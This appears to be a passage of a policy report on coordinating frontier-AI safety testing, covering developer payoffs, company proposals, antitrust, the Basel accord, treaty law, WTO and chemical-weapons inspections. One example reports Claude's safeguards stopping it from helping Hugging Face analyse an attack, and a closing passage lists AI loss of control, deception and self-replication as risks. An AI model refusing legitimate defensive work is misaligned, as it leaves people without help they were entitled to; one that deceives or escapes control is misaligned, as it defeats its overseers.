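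These results rest on assumed payoffs, and nobody has measured the real ones. Developers also differ. Amodei and Altman have called for a slower pace, while Zuckerberg seems to see no need for one. If one developer prefers to ship early whatever the others do, the others can no longer expect all their rivals to test, so they may skip testing too. That is a good reason for a common rule to include penalties, even if most developers are in an assurance game. Firms that would have tested anyway lose little from the penalties, provided that regulators don't often punish firms that comply.

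### Leaving one firm outside the rule

Suppose A's country imposes an expected penalty of 1.5 for shipping early, and B is in a country with no such law. In the prisoner's dilemma, B still ships early. A now gets 1 by testing and 0.5 by shipping early, so it tests. The law has cut A's payoff from 2 to 1 and raised B's from 2 to 4, and B's model is still untested. If enough customers move from A to B, more people could end up using an untested model than before the law passed.

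The best argument for a global rule is that a legislature may weaken a national safety law, or never pass it, if it expects the law to put its own country's firms at a disadvantage. This can happen even if every member wants safer AI.

In the assurance game, by contrast, one country's law would be enough without a treaty. The law makes it nearly certain that A will test, so B does better by testing too, getting 4 instead of 3. The case for a global rule therefore depends on whether some foreign developer would ship early even if it knew that its American rivals had to test. A developer far behind the leaders might do this, because it has little reputation to lose and many customers to gain.

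How much a national rule hurts the firms it covers also depends on how close their foreign rivals are. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A single two-month delay could put an American developer behind its American rivals but would probably not let a Chinese one overtake it. A federal law could therefore remove much of the competitive pressure even without Chinese participation. But if a rule delayed every model by 60 to 90 days and a company trained three a year, the delays would add up to six to nine months annually, which is most of the current lead. A law that also applied to imported models, as the EU's does, would protect American developers at home but not in other markets.

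Amodei proposes lengthening the American lead through tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against smuggling, model theft and unauthorised distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs to copy its abilities). He argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits, The Indian Express reports. In Armstrong's model, a longer lead lets the leader be safer, but export controls could also increase enmity and cancel part of the benefit.

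### What the companies have asked for

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that American regulators treat frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party would test any model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release, subject to protections against political favouritism. This was a considerable change for Anthropic, which had previously concentrated on laws requiring companies to disclose their procedures.

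Employees of frontier AI companies followed on 28 July with a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatories (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

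Senior people at rival companies publicly agreed on the statement, which makes it useful evidence about pressure. It offers less guidance on policy, because the signatories did not specify who would decide that the time had come, or what would happen to a company that carried on. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the text was probably acceptable to the companies.

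Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would get continuing, employee-like access to every frontier developer, with desks, badges and company laptops. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says these limits could cover the compute used, the nature of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with narrow subjects such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons. The evaluators would provide assurance but would not impose penalties. Amodei wrote that regulation is the most effective method because it covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily.

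The 30 November essay sets out five principles for a law covering only frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe them in detail.

1. Companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
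2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models. Regulators could stop a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators would be mandatory.
4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next generation, except for safety work. Regulators could extend the wait.
5. Regulators could block the training or release of models that crossed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

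A federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and companies that complied could still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. This proposal is much closer to an enforceable rule than the White House accord because it has legal duties, outside checks and a serious consequence, but its wording is still imprecise. Amodei leaves an agency to set the capability levels and suggests no figures. Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game.

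Anthropic also postponed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and began a 14-day trial of its own waiting period. Amodei, who heads the company, admits that this is far shorter than the wait he wants the law to require, which would be four to six times as long and would apply to his rivals too. The gap gives a rough idea of how much competition matters, though some of it may reflect caution about an experiment.

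OpenAI has put more faith in agreement among developers. On 22 November Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could monitor their models better, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). A week later the company wrote that shared standards were essential to keep cautious developers from losing out to competitors. Diario TI points out that OpenAI's plan gives government no specific role. Such an agreement could work in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma each signatory would be better off crossing the limits.

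### Who gains from the rule?

Critics suspect that these companies want regulation because it would hurt their competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls the September plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts a burden voluntarily and then gains an advantage when the state imposes it on everyone else. The economist Bruce Yandle called a similar alliance "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the smugglers and preachers who both supported bans on selling alcohol. Il Foglio adds that Anthropic plays both roles, since it argues for the rules on moral grounds and would also benefit from them.

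The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would crush start-ups, and that a slower race would let loss-making companies cut spending without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. It also suggests that open-weight models may be the real target. In one of its examples, Hugging Face wanted to analyse the attack on its systems, but the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude prevented it from helping, so Hugging Face used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model. Rules that drove out such models could remove a tool that defenders need.

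The charge about start-ups is weaker. The framework Anthropic published in June would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A new company with 20 employees would be exempt. But a well-funded challenger could cross the spending threshold before it earned much, and would then face the same compliance costs as Anthropic with far less revenue to cover them.

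Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's worries are genuine but come second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised a record $81 billion. On the day of the second essay, its shares rose 15.9%. Investors evidently didn't mind the six-week delay, and some may have thought a common rule would protect the company's position. They may also have been responding to the essay's description of how Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, which Mynavi News links to falls in the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday that day. One day's prices aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

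Anthropic's lobbying is more revealing than its share price. The company's draft bill, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws, whereas the proposal in the November essay would let states go further. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive writes.

Self-interest alone doesn't discredit the proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rule that makes both firms test benefits them and anyone an untested model might have harmed. The greater concern is a rule that lets firms raise prices or keep out newcomers. A test that any developer can take and pass is fairly safe from this. A limit on the pace of progress is riskier because it resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict supply.

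### Why firms cannot simply agree among themselves

Altman, Musk, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, all say that AI poses an enormous risk. *An easy coordination problem*, an online essay, asks why four such powerful people couldn't just agree to pause. One answer is that such an agreement might be illegal in the United States.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn some automatically, or *per se*, including agreements to restrict output. Felstead warns that a joint pause could look like this kind of agreement, since each lab would be promising its rivals to hold back its own products. A court could therefore find it illegal without considering whether it prevented a catastrophe.

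The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others then pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each lab decided for itself under public pressure, there would be little legal risk, because there would be no agreement. A formal contract to pause would carry the most risk. Separate contracts between each lab and a shared auditor would carry somewhat less, but one firm's failed test would still reduce another firm's output. Felstead notes that the commitments, notification, verification and consequences that make a pause effective also help a plaintiff prove that the firms had an agreement.

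Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. Firms that lose an antitrust case can owe three times the damage they caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement. Holland & Knight advises that a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each firm setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together. But joint research would do much less than a shared slowdown to keep cautious firms from losing ground to competitors.

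Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of his proposal within hours. But lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. If Congress instead required developers to stop at a specified level of capability, they would be obeying the law by stopping, and Felstead thinks the antitrust problem would largely disappear. A binding rule therefore has an advantage over a voluntary one even if every developer is honest.

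### A test case: the Basel capital accord

Bank regulators faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A bank pays for its loans partly with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Capital usually costs more than deposits, so a bank that holds less of it can offer cheaper loans. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that they would lose business to foreign rivals, especially Japanese banks, which held less.

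American and British regulators agreed on a common standard for banks in January 1987. Foreign banks then had reason to fear that they would have to meet it in New York and London even if their own governments did not adopt it. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from twelve countries including Japan, announced a standard for all internationally active banks. One declared aim was to reduce "an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks".

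The 1988 Basel Accord required banks to have capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Ordinary company loans counted in full, home mortgages at 50%, loans to banks in rich countries at 20%, and loans to those countries' governments usually at zero. A $100 million loan to a company therefore required $8 million of capital, and $100 million of mortgages required $4 million. Members turned the accord into national rules although it was not a treaty and contained no fines, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted some version.

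Banks became better protected after the Basel accord. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson et al., 1999), a Basel Committee study, found that the average capital ratio of major banks in the leading industrial countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The accord may not explain all of the increase, since the United States also passed a tough banking law in 1991 and investors had become warier of weak banks. But countries did jointly raise standards that they had been reluctant to raise alone.

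The 1988 Basle Accord was less successful at levelling competition between banks. John Wagster's *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) used share prices to show that shareholders in Japanese banks gained as the accord took shape, which suggests investors didn't expect these banks to lose their advantage. Japan had negotiated the right to count 45% of the unrealised gains on banks' shareholdings as capital. This looked generous until the Tokyo stock market lost more than half its value between 1989 and 1992. Hal Scott and Shinsaku Iwahara argued in *In Search of a Level Playing Field* (1994) that a common capital ratio couldn't equalise competition because taxes, accounting rules and government support for failing banks still differed. A common AI test would similarly leave differences in subsidies, electricity prices and access to chips.

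Banks also adapted to the exact wording of the capital rules. An unused credit line lasting up to a year required no capital, so they offered companies lines lasting 364 days. Loans to the safest companies required as much capital as loans to shaky ones, which gave banks a reason to sell their safe loans and keep the risky ones. David Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve, described several such techniques in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000) and warned that a bank using them could be weaker than its capital ratio suggested. An AI developer could similarly train a model just below a compute threshold, or call a public release an experiment.

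American self-interest does not seem to have ruined the Basel Accord on bank capital. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians promoted it largely to shift costs onto Japanese banks, yet the banks' capital still rose. This should somewhat reassure anyone worried about Anthropic's motives. However, the twelve countries that agreed to the accord were mostly close allies, and banks already had to report their capital to supervisors who knew how to check it.

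Those supervisors also worked for the governments of the countries whose banks they were checking. When Japan's banks got into trouble in the 1990s, Japanese officials let them count expected future tax savings as capital, which made some weak banks appear sound. The Basel Committee did not begin regular reviews of its members' rules until 2012. An American or Chinese regulator deciding whether to fail its own country's leading model would have at least as strong a reason to be lenient.

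## How a treaty would limit what a government can order

Japanese officials broke no international law when they were lenient with their own banks, because the Basel Accord was only an agreement among supervisors. A treaty could make such leniency unlawful. It could also forbid a government from ordering an unsafe launch, which a rule for companies alone cannot do. But a treaty usually binds a developer only through national law, and a government that wants to break the treaty has several ways to do so.

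### From the treaty to the company

Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires states to carry out their treaties in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using their own law as an excuse for failing to do so. The United States would therefore be in breach of an AI treaty it had joined if Congress never passed the law needed to implement it. China has joined the Vienna Convention. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

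Other rules determine when a state is responsible for someone's conduct. The UN's International Law Commission set them out in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which international courts often apply even though they are not a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, and conduct can be attributable in several ways.

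- Article 4 covers anything that an organ of the state does, at any level of government. A ministry's order to skip a test is the state's own act, even if the developer ignores it.
- Article 5 covers other bodies that exercise governmental authority under the law, such as a private laboratory that certifies models for the government.
- Article 7 makes the state responsible even for officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in their official capacity.
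- Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, such as a private developer that releases a model because a ministry told it to. An oral instruction counts, if anyone can prove it.

Article 8 requires more than general influence over a company. When the International Court of Justice decided in 2007 whether Serbia was responsible for the Srebrenica massacre, it required proof that Serbia had directed that particular operation. Serbia's broad support for the Bosnian Serb forces was not enough. By the same reasoning, investment by Chinese cities did not make Zhipu's launches acts of the state.

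The Communist Party directs the Chinese state but is not formally one of its ministries, so Beijing could argue that instructions a party secretary gave by phone were not an act of the government. An international court might consider who actually held power rather than the Party's formal status, but a treaty could avoid the argument by naming the Party.

A developer that launches early to beat a rival is not acting for the state. A treaty therefore needs each government to promise both that it will not order or induce a developer to skip a test and that it will make its developers test. Keeping the second promise normally requires a national law.

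In the United States, the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but courts directly enforce only those they consider "self-executing", meaning that they need no further legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court considered an International Court of Justice ruling that American courts must review the cases of 51 Mexicans whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. The Supreme Court agreed that the United States had an international duty to comply, but held that neither the ruling nor a memorandum from President Bush bound the Texas courts. Texas executed José Medellín that August. An AI treaty would almost certainly need an act of Congress to create duties and fines for companies, and a later Congress could override it.

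In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties. The constitution does not specify whether a treaty outranks an ordinary law. In 2002 the Supreme People's Court told judges to decide trade cases under Chinese law and, when a provision had more than one reasonable interpretation, to choose the one that fits China's treaty obligations. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 commits China to performing treaties in good faith, but without harming sovereignty, security or the public interest. A ministry that wanted to ignore an AI treaty could cite that condition at home, but China could not use it to justify a breach under international law.

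### A ministry orders an early release

In a hypothetical case, the United States and China have joined a treaty and passed the laws to implement it. Any model above a compute threshold must complete eight weeks of tests before release. Governments may not order or induce a developer to skip the tests, and international inspectors can examine the results. Three weeks into the tests of a new Chinese model, a ministry calls the developer's chief executive and asks for the model to be released within days, to coincide with a state visit.

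The ministry has already broken the treaty by asking. If the developer launches, China also breaks its promise to make developers test.

The developer can stall, ask for the order in writing, tell the inspectors or go to court. China's Administrative Litigation Law lets companies sue government agencies, but it excludes acts of state in fields such as defence and foreign affairs. If the order came by phone, a judge would also have little to examine. Even a company that won would need the ministry's goodwill the following year. The developer will probably comply, or negotiate for a few more weeks.

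Inspectors can see that a model is on sale and that its tests are unfinished, but not whether an official ordered the release by phone. The treaty would be easier to enforce if each state were responsible for any untested release by its developers, whether or not the government ordered it. Article 14 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allows for this kind of duty, since a state that has promised to prevent an event is in breach for as long as the event continues. Inspectors would then need to prove only that the developer released the model without finishing its tests. The drawback is that a government would be answerable for a reckless developer it had honestly tried to stop. That seems acceptable, since otherwise a government could escape blame by giving its orders orally.

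The United States can demand an explanation, the withdrawal of the model and compensation. If China refuses, the United States can take countermeasures, which are proportionate steps that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a trade concession. China can take down a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. For open-weight models, the threat of countermeasures therefore has to deter the launch itself.

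The ministry can drop its request, deny having made it, or plead necessity. An embarrassing state visit would not justify that plea, because Article 25 excuses a breach on grounds of necessity only if the breach is the sole way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril" that the state did not help to create.

The ministry might instead persuade its government to leave the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The period is based on a scenario in which an outsider is about to catch up with the members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would have time to stay ahead. The notice period would also prevent a government from making this launch lawful by withdrawing. If it gave notice on the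 day of the phone call, it would still have to complete the remaining five weeks of tests and comply with the treaty for nearly three more months after that.

### An American agency orders a safeguard removed

Suppose the treaty also requires developers to keep a safeguard that stops their models from carrying out cyberattacks. An American agency orders a developer to supply a copy of its model without the safeguard for an intelligence contractor to use, and says that national security requires this.

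The American developer has a better chance in court than its Chinese counterpart, as Anthropic's victory in California suggests, but Anthropic's defeat in Washington shows that it could still lose. The outcome depends largely on the law Congress passes to implement the treaty. If that law gave developers no right to refuse an order, a judge might find that the treaty binds the United States but gives the company no rights it can enforce. The agency might also use the Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth considered using against Anthropic. That act shields companies from liability for obeying an order and makes wilful refusal a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison.

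The inspectors are also in a weaker position than they would be in China. Nobody has launched anything, the contractor's copy is classified, and the public version still has its safeguard. China may suspect a breach but have no evidence to take to a panel. If an employee leaks the order, the agency can ask the President to keep inspectors out. And if the treaty exempts military and intelligence uses, as the EU's AI Act does for military ones, the order may not have been a breach.

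This difference depends more on secrecy than on nationality. A Chinese ministry that wanted a stripped-down model for the army could hide it just as well, and an American official who demanded an early public launch would be just as easy to catch.

The treaty itself would not give a developer the right to refuse a government order. It would oblige governments to stay within the rule, but a company could enforce that obligation in court only if a national statute gave it the right to do so. A government that pressured a developer to break the rule could, however, face consequences under the treaty. This offers some protection against an order to release a model publicly, but very little against an order to supply one secretly. Like any common rule, the treaty would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, but that would not help a developer resist either order.

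### China's promises to the World Trade Organization

China has already made promises much like the ones an AI treaty would need. When it negotiated its entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which it joined in December 2001, some members worried that Beijing would continue to influence what state companies bought and sold. Paragraph 46 of the negotiating group's report records Beijing's promise that state-owned and state-invested companies would trade "based solely on commercial considerations". The government would not influence their commercial decisions "directly or indirectly", including on the quantity, value or origin of goods, except as WTO rules allow. Under paragraph 49, technology transfer "would only require agreement between the parties to the investment".

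The protocol in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) made the commitments in that report part of the treaty. It also forbids officials to make the right to import or invest conditional on "the transfer of technology". In other clauses, which deal with informal power, China agreed to enforce only trade measures it had published and to let companies appeal official decisions to an impartial tribunal "without penalty".

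China has mostly complied in the WTO disputes that other countries have brought against it. In *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, the trade lawyer Weihuan Zhou counts 34 matters up to October 2021, 27 of them complete. China had settled 15 and carried out rulings in 12, with one major failure, over imported films. Zhou considers this record better than those of the system's other main users, leaving aside disputes about anti-dumping and similar duties. Bacchus, Lester and Zhu (2018) also thought China did a "reasonably good job" of complying with complaints.

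Some of these changes mattered to Beijing. It gave up a state monopoly on importing books and recordings, which it had long considered essential to censorship, though it continued to censor. It also removed export duties and quotas on rare earths, metals it regarded as strategic.

This record is less reassuring about secret orders, because the complaints dealt mainly with written laws, taxes, duties and subsidies. According to Zhou, no country had ever used paragraph 46 in a dispute. The National Foundation for American Policy's *Rethinking China Trade Policy* (2021) also lists the promise about state companies among commitments that have "long been overlooked". A possible case arose in 2020, when Chinese officials reportedly told state-owned importers, informally, to stop buying Australian coal. If they did, they were influencing the origin of goods that state companies bought, which paragraph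 46 forbids. Australia brought WTO cases over China's published duties on its barley and wine, but not over coal. Zhou notes that unwritten measures are hard to challenge.

The promise on technology transfer did lead to disputes, and the United States and the European Union each brought a case in 2018. China revised the laws and regulations at issue, and its Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, forbids officials to force technology transfer by administrative means. China also accepted more detailed rules in its "Phase One" trade agreement with the United States. Neither case produced a ruling on whether officials had pressed foreign companies in private. Zhou expects compliance to remain hard to monitor unless China's review of foreign investments becomes more transparent.

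American officials still see a problem. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) lists state-owned companies and technology transfer among its concerns in its *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026). Its annual review of intellectual property also appears to raise technology transfer, judging by China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026). USTR is also investigating whether China has kept the Phase One agreement, according to the law firm Wiley's *USTR Releases the President's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda* (2026). The think tank ITIF's *Comments to USTR Section 301 China's Implementation of POA Commitments* (2025), submitted to that investigation, says that China has not made state companies operate on a purely commercial basis.

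These critics have an interest in the argument, and China makes similar accusations. Its commerce ministry has published a yearly report on American violations since 2023 (MOFCOM, 2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says* quotes a more telling admission from one of the American reports, that the "vast majority" of the harm comes from China's state-led economic model and not from breaches of WTO rules. So China could obey most of the rules that other countries enforced and still direct its economy.

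An AI treaty could avoid some of these weaknesses. "Commercial considerations" is a vague standard, and a complainant has to prove why a company bought something. It is much easier to establish whether a model completed a specified test before its launch. Slow enforcement would be harder to fix. The litigated cases against China, except those over anti-dumping and similar duties, all took at least three years from the first consultations to compliance, and the WTO does not penalise a country for what it gained in the meantime. China kept its illegal charges on foreign car parts for about three and a half years, by which time its car industry had become the second largest in the world.

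Other countries could demand special commitments from China because it wanted to join. Now that China is a member, NFAP points out, it can block any new rule by withholding its consent. The United States and China would probably both be founding members of an AI treaty, so neither could make the other's entry conditional on extra promises. Any clause about informal orders would have to be in the original text.

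### Foreign inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to what an AI treaty would do. Ordinary chemical companies handle substances that can also go into weapons, so the convention lets international inspectors into their plants. Member governments may also never "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids. An AI treaty could copy this clause almost word for word, since "induce" would cover a subsidy or a hint as well as an order.

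The United States and China both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so both have accepted that foreign inspectors may check what private companies are doing on their territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections and carries out about 240 at industrial sites in a normal year. China says it has received several hundred inspections of all kinds. The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons stockpile in Kentucky in July 2023.

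The convention did not affect American companies until Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, 18 months after ratification. Inspections of private plants began only in 2000. Until then, the United States was failing to meet its obligations, while inspectors were already visiting chemical companies in other countries.

The main association of American chemical manufacturers supported ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because it restricts trade with countries that stay outside. Opponents had predicted that inspections would be a burden, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* warned that American chemical companies would face heavy costs and that even farms using certain fertilisers might have to admit inspectors.

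The convention has worked less well against governments determined to break it. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons several times in 2017 and 2018. Routine visits to declared factories were unlikely to prevent this. The convention's most powerful check is the "challenge inspection", which any member can request at short notice, anywhere on the territory of another member it suspects of cheating. The accused state has no right to refuse. No member is known to have requested one, so there is no evidence of how well these inspections work.

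The United States has also made it easier for itself to refuse inspections. Section 6726 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code makes it illegal for anyone, including a chemical company, to wilfully keep inspectors out, but section 6727 lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". An AI developer under pressure from its government needs the opposite arrangement, in which the company can let inspectors in and officials cannot stop it.

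Other provisions tighten the government's control over inspections. If the owner of a site does not consent to a challenge inspection, officials must first show a judge probable cause to believe someone is breaking the law, and give the judge the evidence or reasons that the accusing country supplied. A foreign government relying on a spy might prefer to drop the request rather than let a judge see its evidence. The President can also object to an individual inspector, for example as a risk to the country's "economic well-being", and the U.S. Code bars courts from reviewing the objection. The Senate ratified the convention on condition that no sample collected in the United States would go abroad for analysis.

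There seems to be no public case of a president using section 6727. The provision may still have deterred requests, because a country that expects a refusal has less reason to ask.

### National-security exceptions

A presidential refusal under section 6727 would be lawful in the United States but would probably breach the convention, which allows no reservations to its main articles. Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* would bar the United States from using the statute as a defence. But an American company would still have to obey the President, and no foreign court could make the President reverse the decision.

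Some treaties contain a security exception. The WTO's main agreement on goods allows a state to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations, including war and other emergencies in international relations. The United States has long argued that the words "it considers" leave the decision entirely to the state. In 2019 a WTO panel hearing a dispute between Ukraine and Russia disagreed, and decided that judges could check whether an emergency existed. Panels used similar reasoning in 2022 when they ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States rejected those rulings and kept the tariffs. China also cited national security in April 2025, when it required export licences for seven rare earths, ten years after removing its illegal restrictions on rare earths.

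An exception as wide as the American reading would ruin an AI treaty, because both governments already describe frontier AI as a matter of national security and could invoke it for almost any model. But without any exception, neither is likely to join. Finke expects governments to care a good deal about their sovereignty and to be more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little of it.

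A narrower exception could depend on what the government orders. A government has a plausible reason to keep foreigners away from a model it uses for military planning, but it is much harder to see why security would require releasing an untested model to the public. The treaty could allow no exception for public releases. For inspections, it could let a government withhold particular documents or delay a visit for a fixed number of days, if the head of government signed the refusal and offered the inspectors other evidence. The refusal would at least show the other side where to look. Secret military models would still be largely outside the treaty, even though a model can escape from a military laboratory as easily as from a commercial one.

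### When the state is both enforcer and offender

An AI treaty would rely on the Chinese government to punish developers that skip tests, even though the same government might have told them to skip those tests. In the United States, it would rely on federal regulators, who answer to the same President as the Pentagon. A government is unlikely to fine a company for obeying its orders, so on this view a treaty protects developers only from pressure that their governments already dislike.

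One reply is that international inspectors would also check. A ministry can tell its own regulator to approve an unfinished test, but it cannot make these inspectors agree. A government can expel them, as North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in 2002 and 2009, but this alerts other countries. The reply is fairly strong for public releases, where inspectors need only a few facts, and weak for classified models. Inspection also requires a body that can rule on the findings and that no member can disable. The WTO's appeal court has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, so a state that loses a case can now appeal to a court that cannot rule on it. Zhou notes that the United States, the European Union and China have all taken advantage of this.

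Reciprocity may also deter a government from ordering developers to break the treaty. If Beijing orders an early launch, Washington may stop holding its own developers to the treaty, so Chinese officials would have to weigh one early launch against many untested American models. This works if each government values the other's restraint more than its own freedom, as in the assurance game between two developers, but not if one believes that the next model could give it a decisive lead. Finke is not optimistic about material incentives. Finke assumes that the great powers cannot physically halt each other's AI development, so their main reason to comply would be to avoid damaging their reputations.

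The objection also assumes that the government is united, but one ministry may want a launch while another wants to preserve the treaty. Zhou argues that China's leaders have used WTO rulings as outside pressure for economic reforms at home. An AI treaty might similarly help Chinese officials who favour caution to persuade their colleagues. But China complied most readily when a ruling suited its own plans. For example, it scrapped subsidies for wind-power equipment when this did little harm to the industry. The same pressure would not sway leaders who had agreed that they wanted the model released.

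The remaining option is to give developers a defence in national law. The treaty could require each country to pass a law under which a company commits no offence if it refuses an instruction to release a model before its tests are complete or to remove a required safeguard. The defence would not apply to instructions that make a model safer. Only written and signed instructions would have legal force, and the company would have to send a copy of each to the inspectors within, say, 72 hours. If an agency cancelled the company's licence or contract within a year of a refusal, the agency would have to prove that it had another reason.

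If a US statute like this had included Anthropic's restrictions among its required safeguards, the company would not have needed to rely on free speech, and the Pentagon could not have defended the designation simply by pointing to those restrictions. However, the President and Congress would have to agree to limit their own powers, and a later Congress could restore them.

In China, the statute would be much weaker, because the courts answer to the Communist Party. China promised the WTO that it would enforce only published measures and let companies appeal without penalty, yet officials reportedly still guide purchases of coal and chips by word of mouth. A developer might not dare to use a right to refuse, so officials' duty to put instructions in writing may be more useful to it. An executive can ask for a signature without openly defying anyone, and an official who knows that foreign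 inspectors will receive a copy may decide that the launch can wait five weeks.

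## What a common standard would require and how it could be checked

Inspectors can establish a breach only if the treaty specifies what a developer must do. The earlier example of eight weeks of tests doesn't specify what the testers should look for, and American and Chinese officials don't mean quite the same thing by "AI safety".

### What each side calls safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Officials also use it for political security, which means protecting Communist Party rule. The national standards that grew out of the filing test took effect in November 2025. According to the China Media Project, a research group, they list 31 risks, with violations of core socialist values still first. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A body that helped draft the standards also helped produce a set of sample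 questions, which treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research and public art as possible extremism.

The project's researcher, Alex Colville, asked three Chinese models in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and instead described the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's Qwen suggested some programmes, along with official initiatives. A Chinese regulator could count Zhipu's and DeepSeek's answers as safe, but most American testers would consider them merely unhelpful.

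American developers and legislators mostly use "safety" to mean preventing severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. Chinese critics dispute that this usage is neutral. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong complains that American institutions write the standards for judging American products, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer assessed its own product. The complaint has some merit, since the White House accord apparently lets each company choose its own auditor.

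Official or officially supported documents in both China and the United States name at least three of the same dangers: loss of control, cyberattack and biological weapons.

Loss of control is a concern in both China's Framework 3.0 and the White House accord. In a report with contributions from staff at Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also count it among the catastrophic risks, along with deception and self-replication. But they consider crime, false information and failures of critical systems more pressing today, because these have already caused harm. Researchers still know little about what could trigger a catastrophe, so the report recommends assessing the risk of one in advance.

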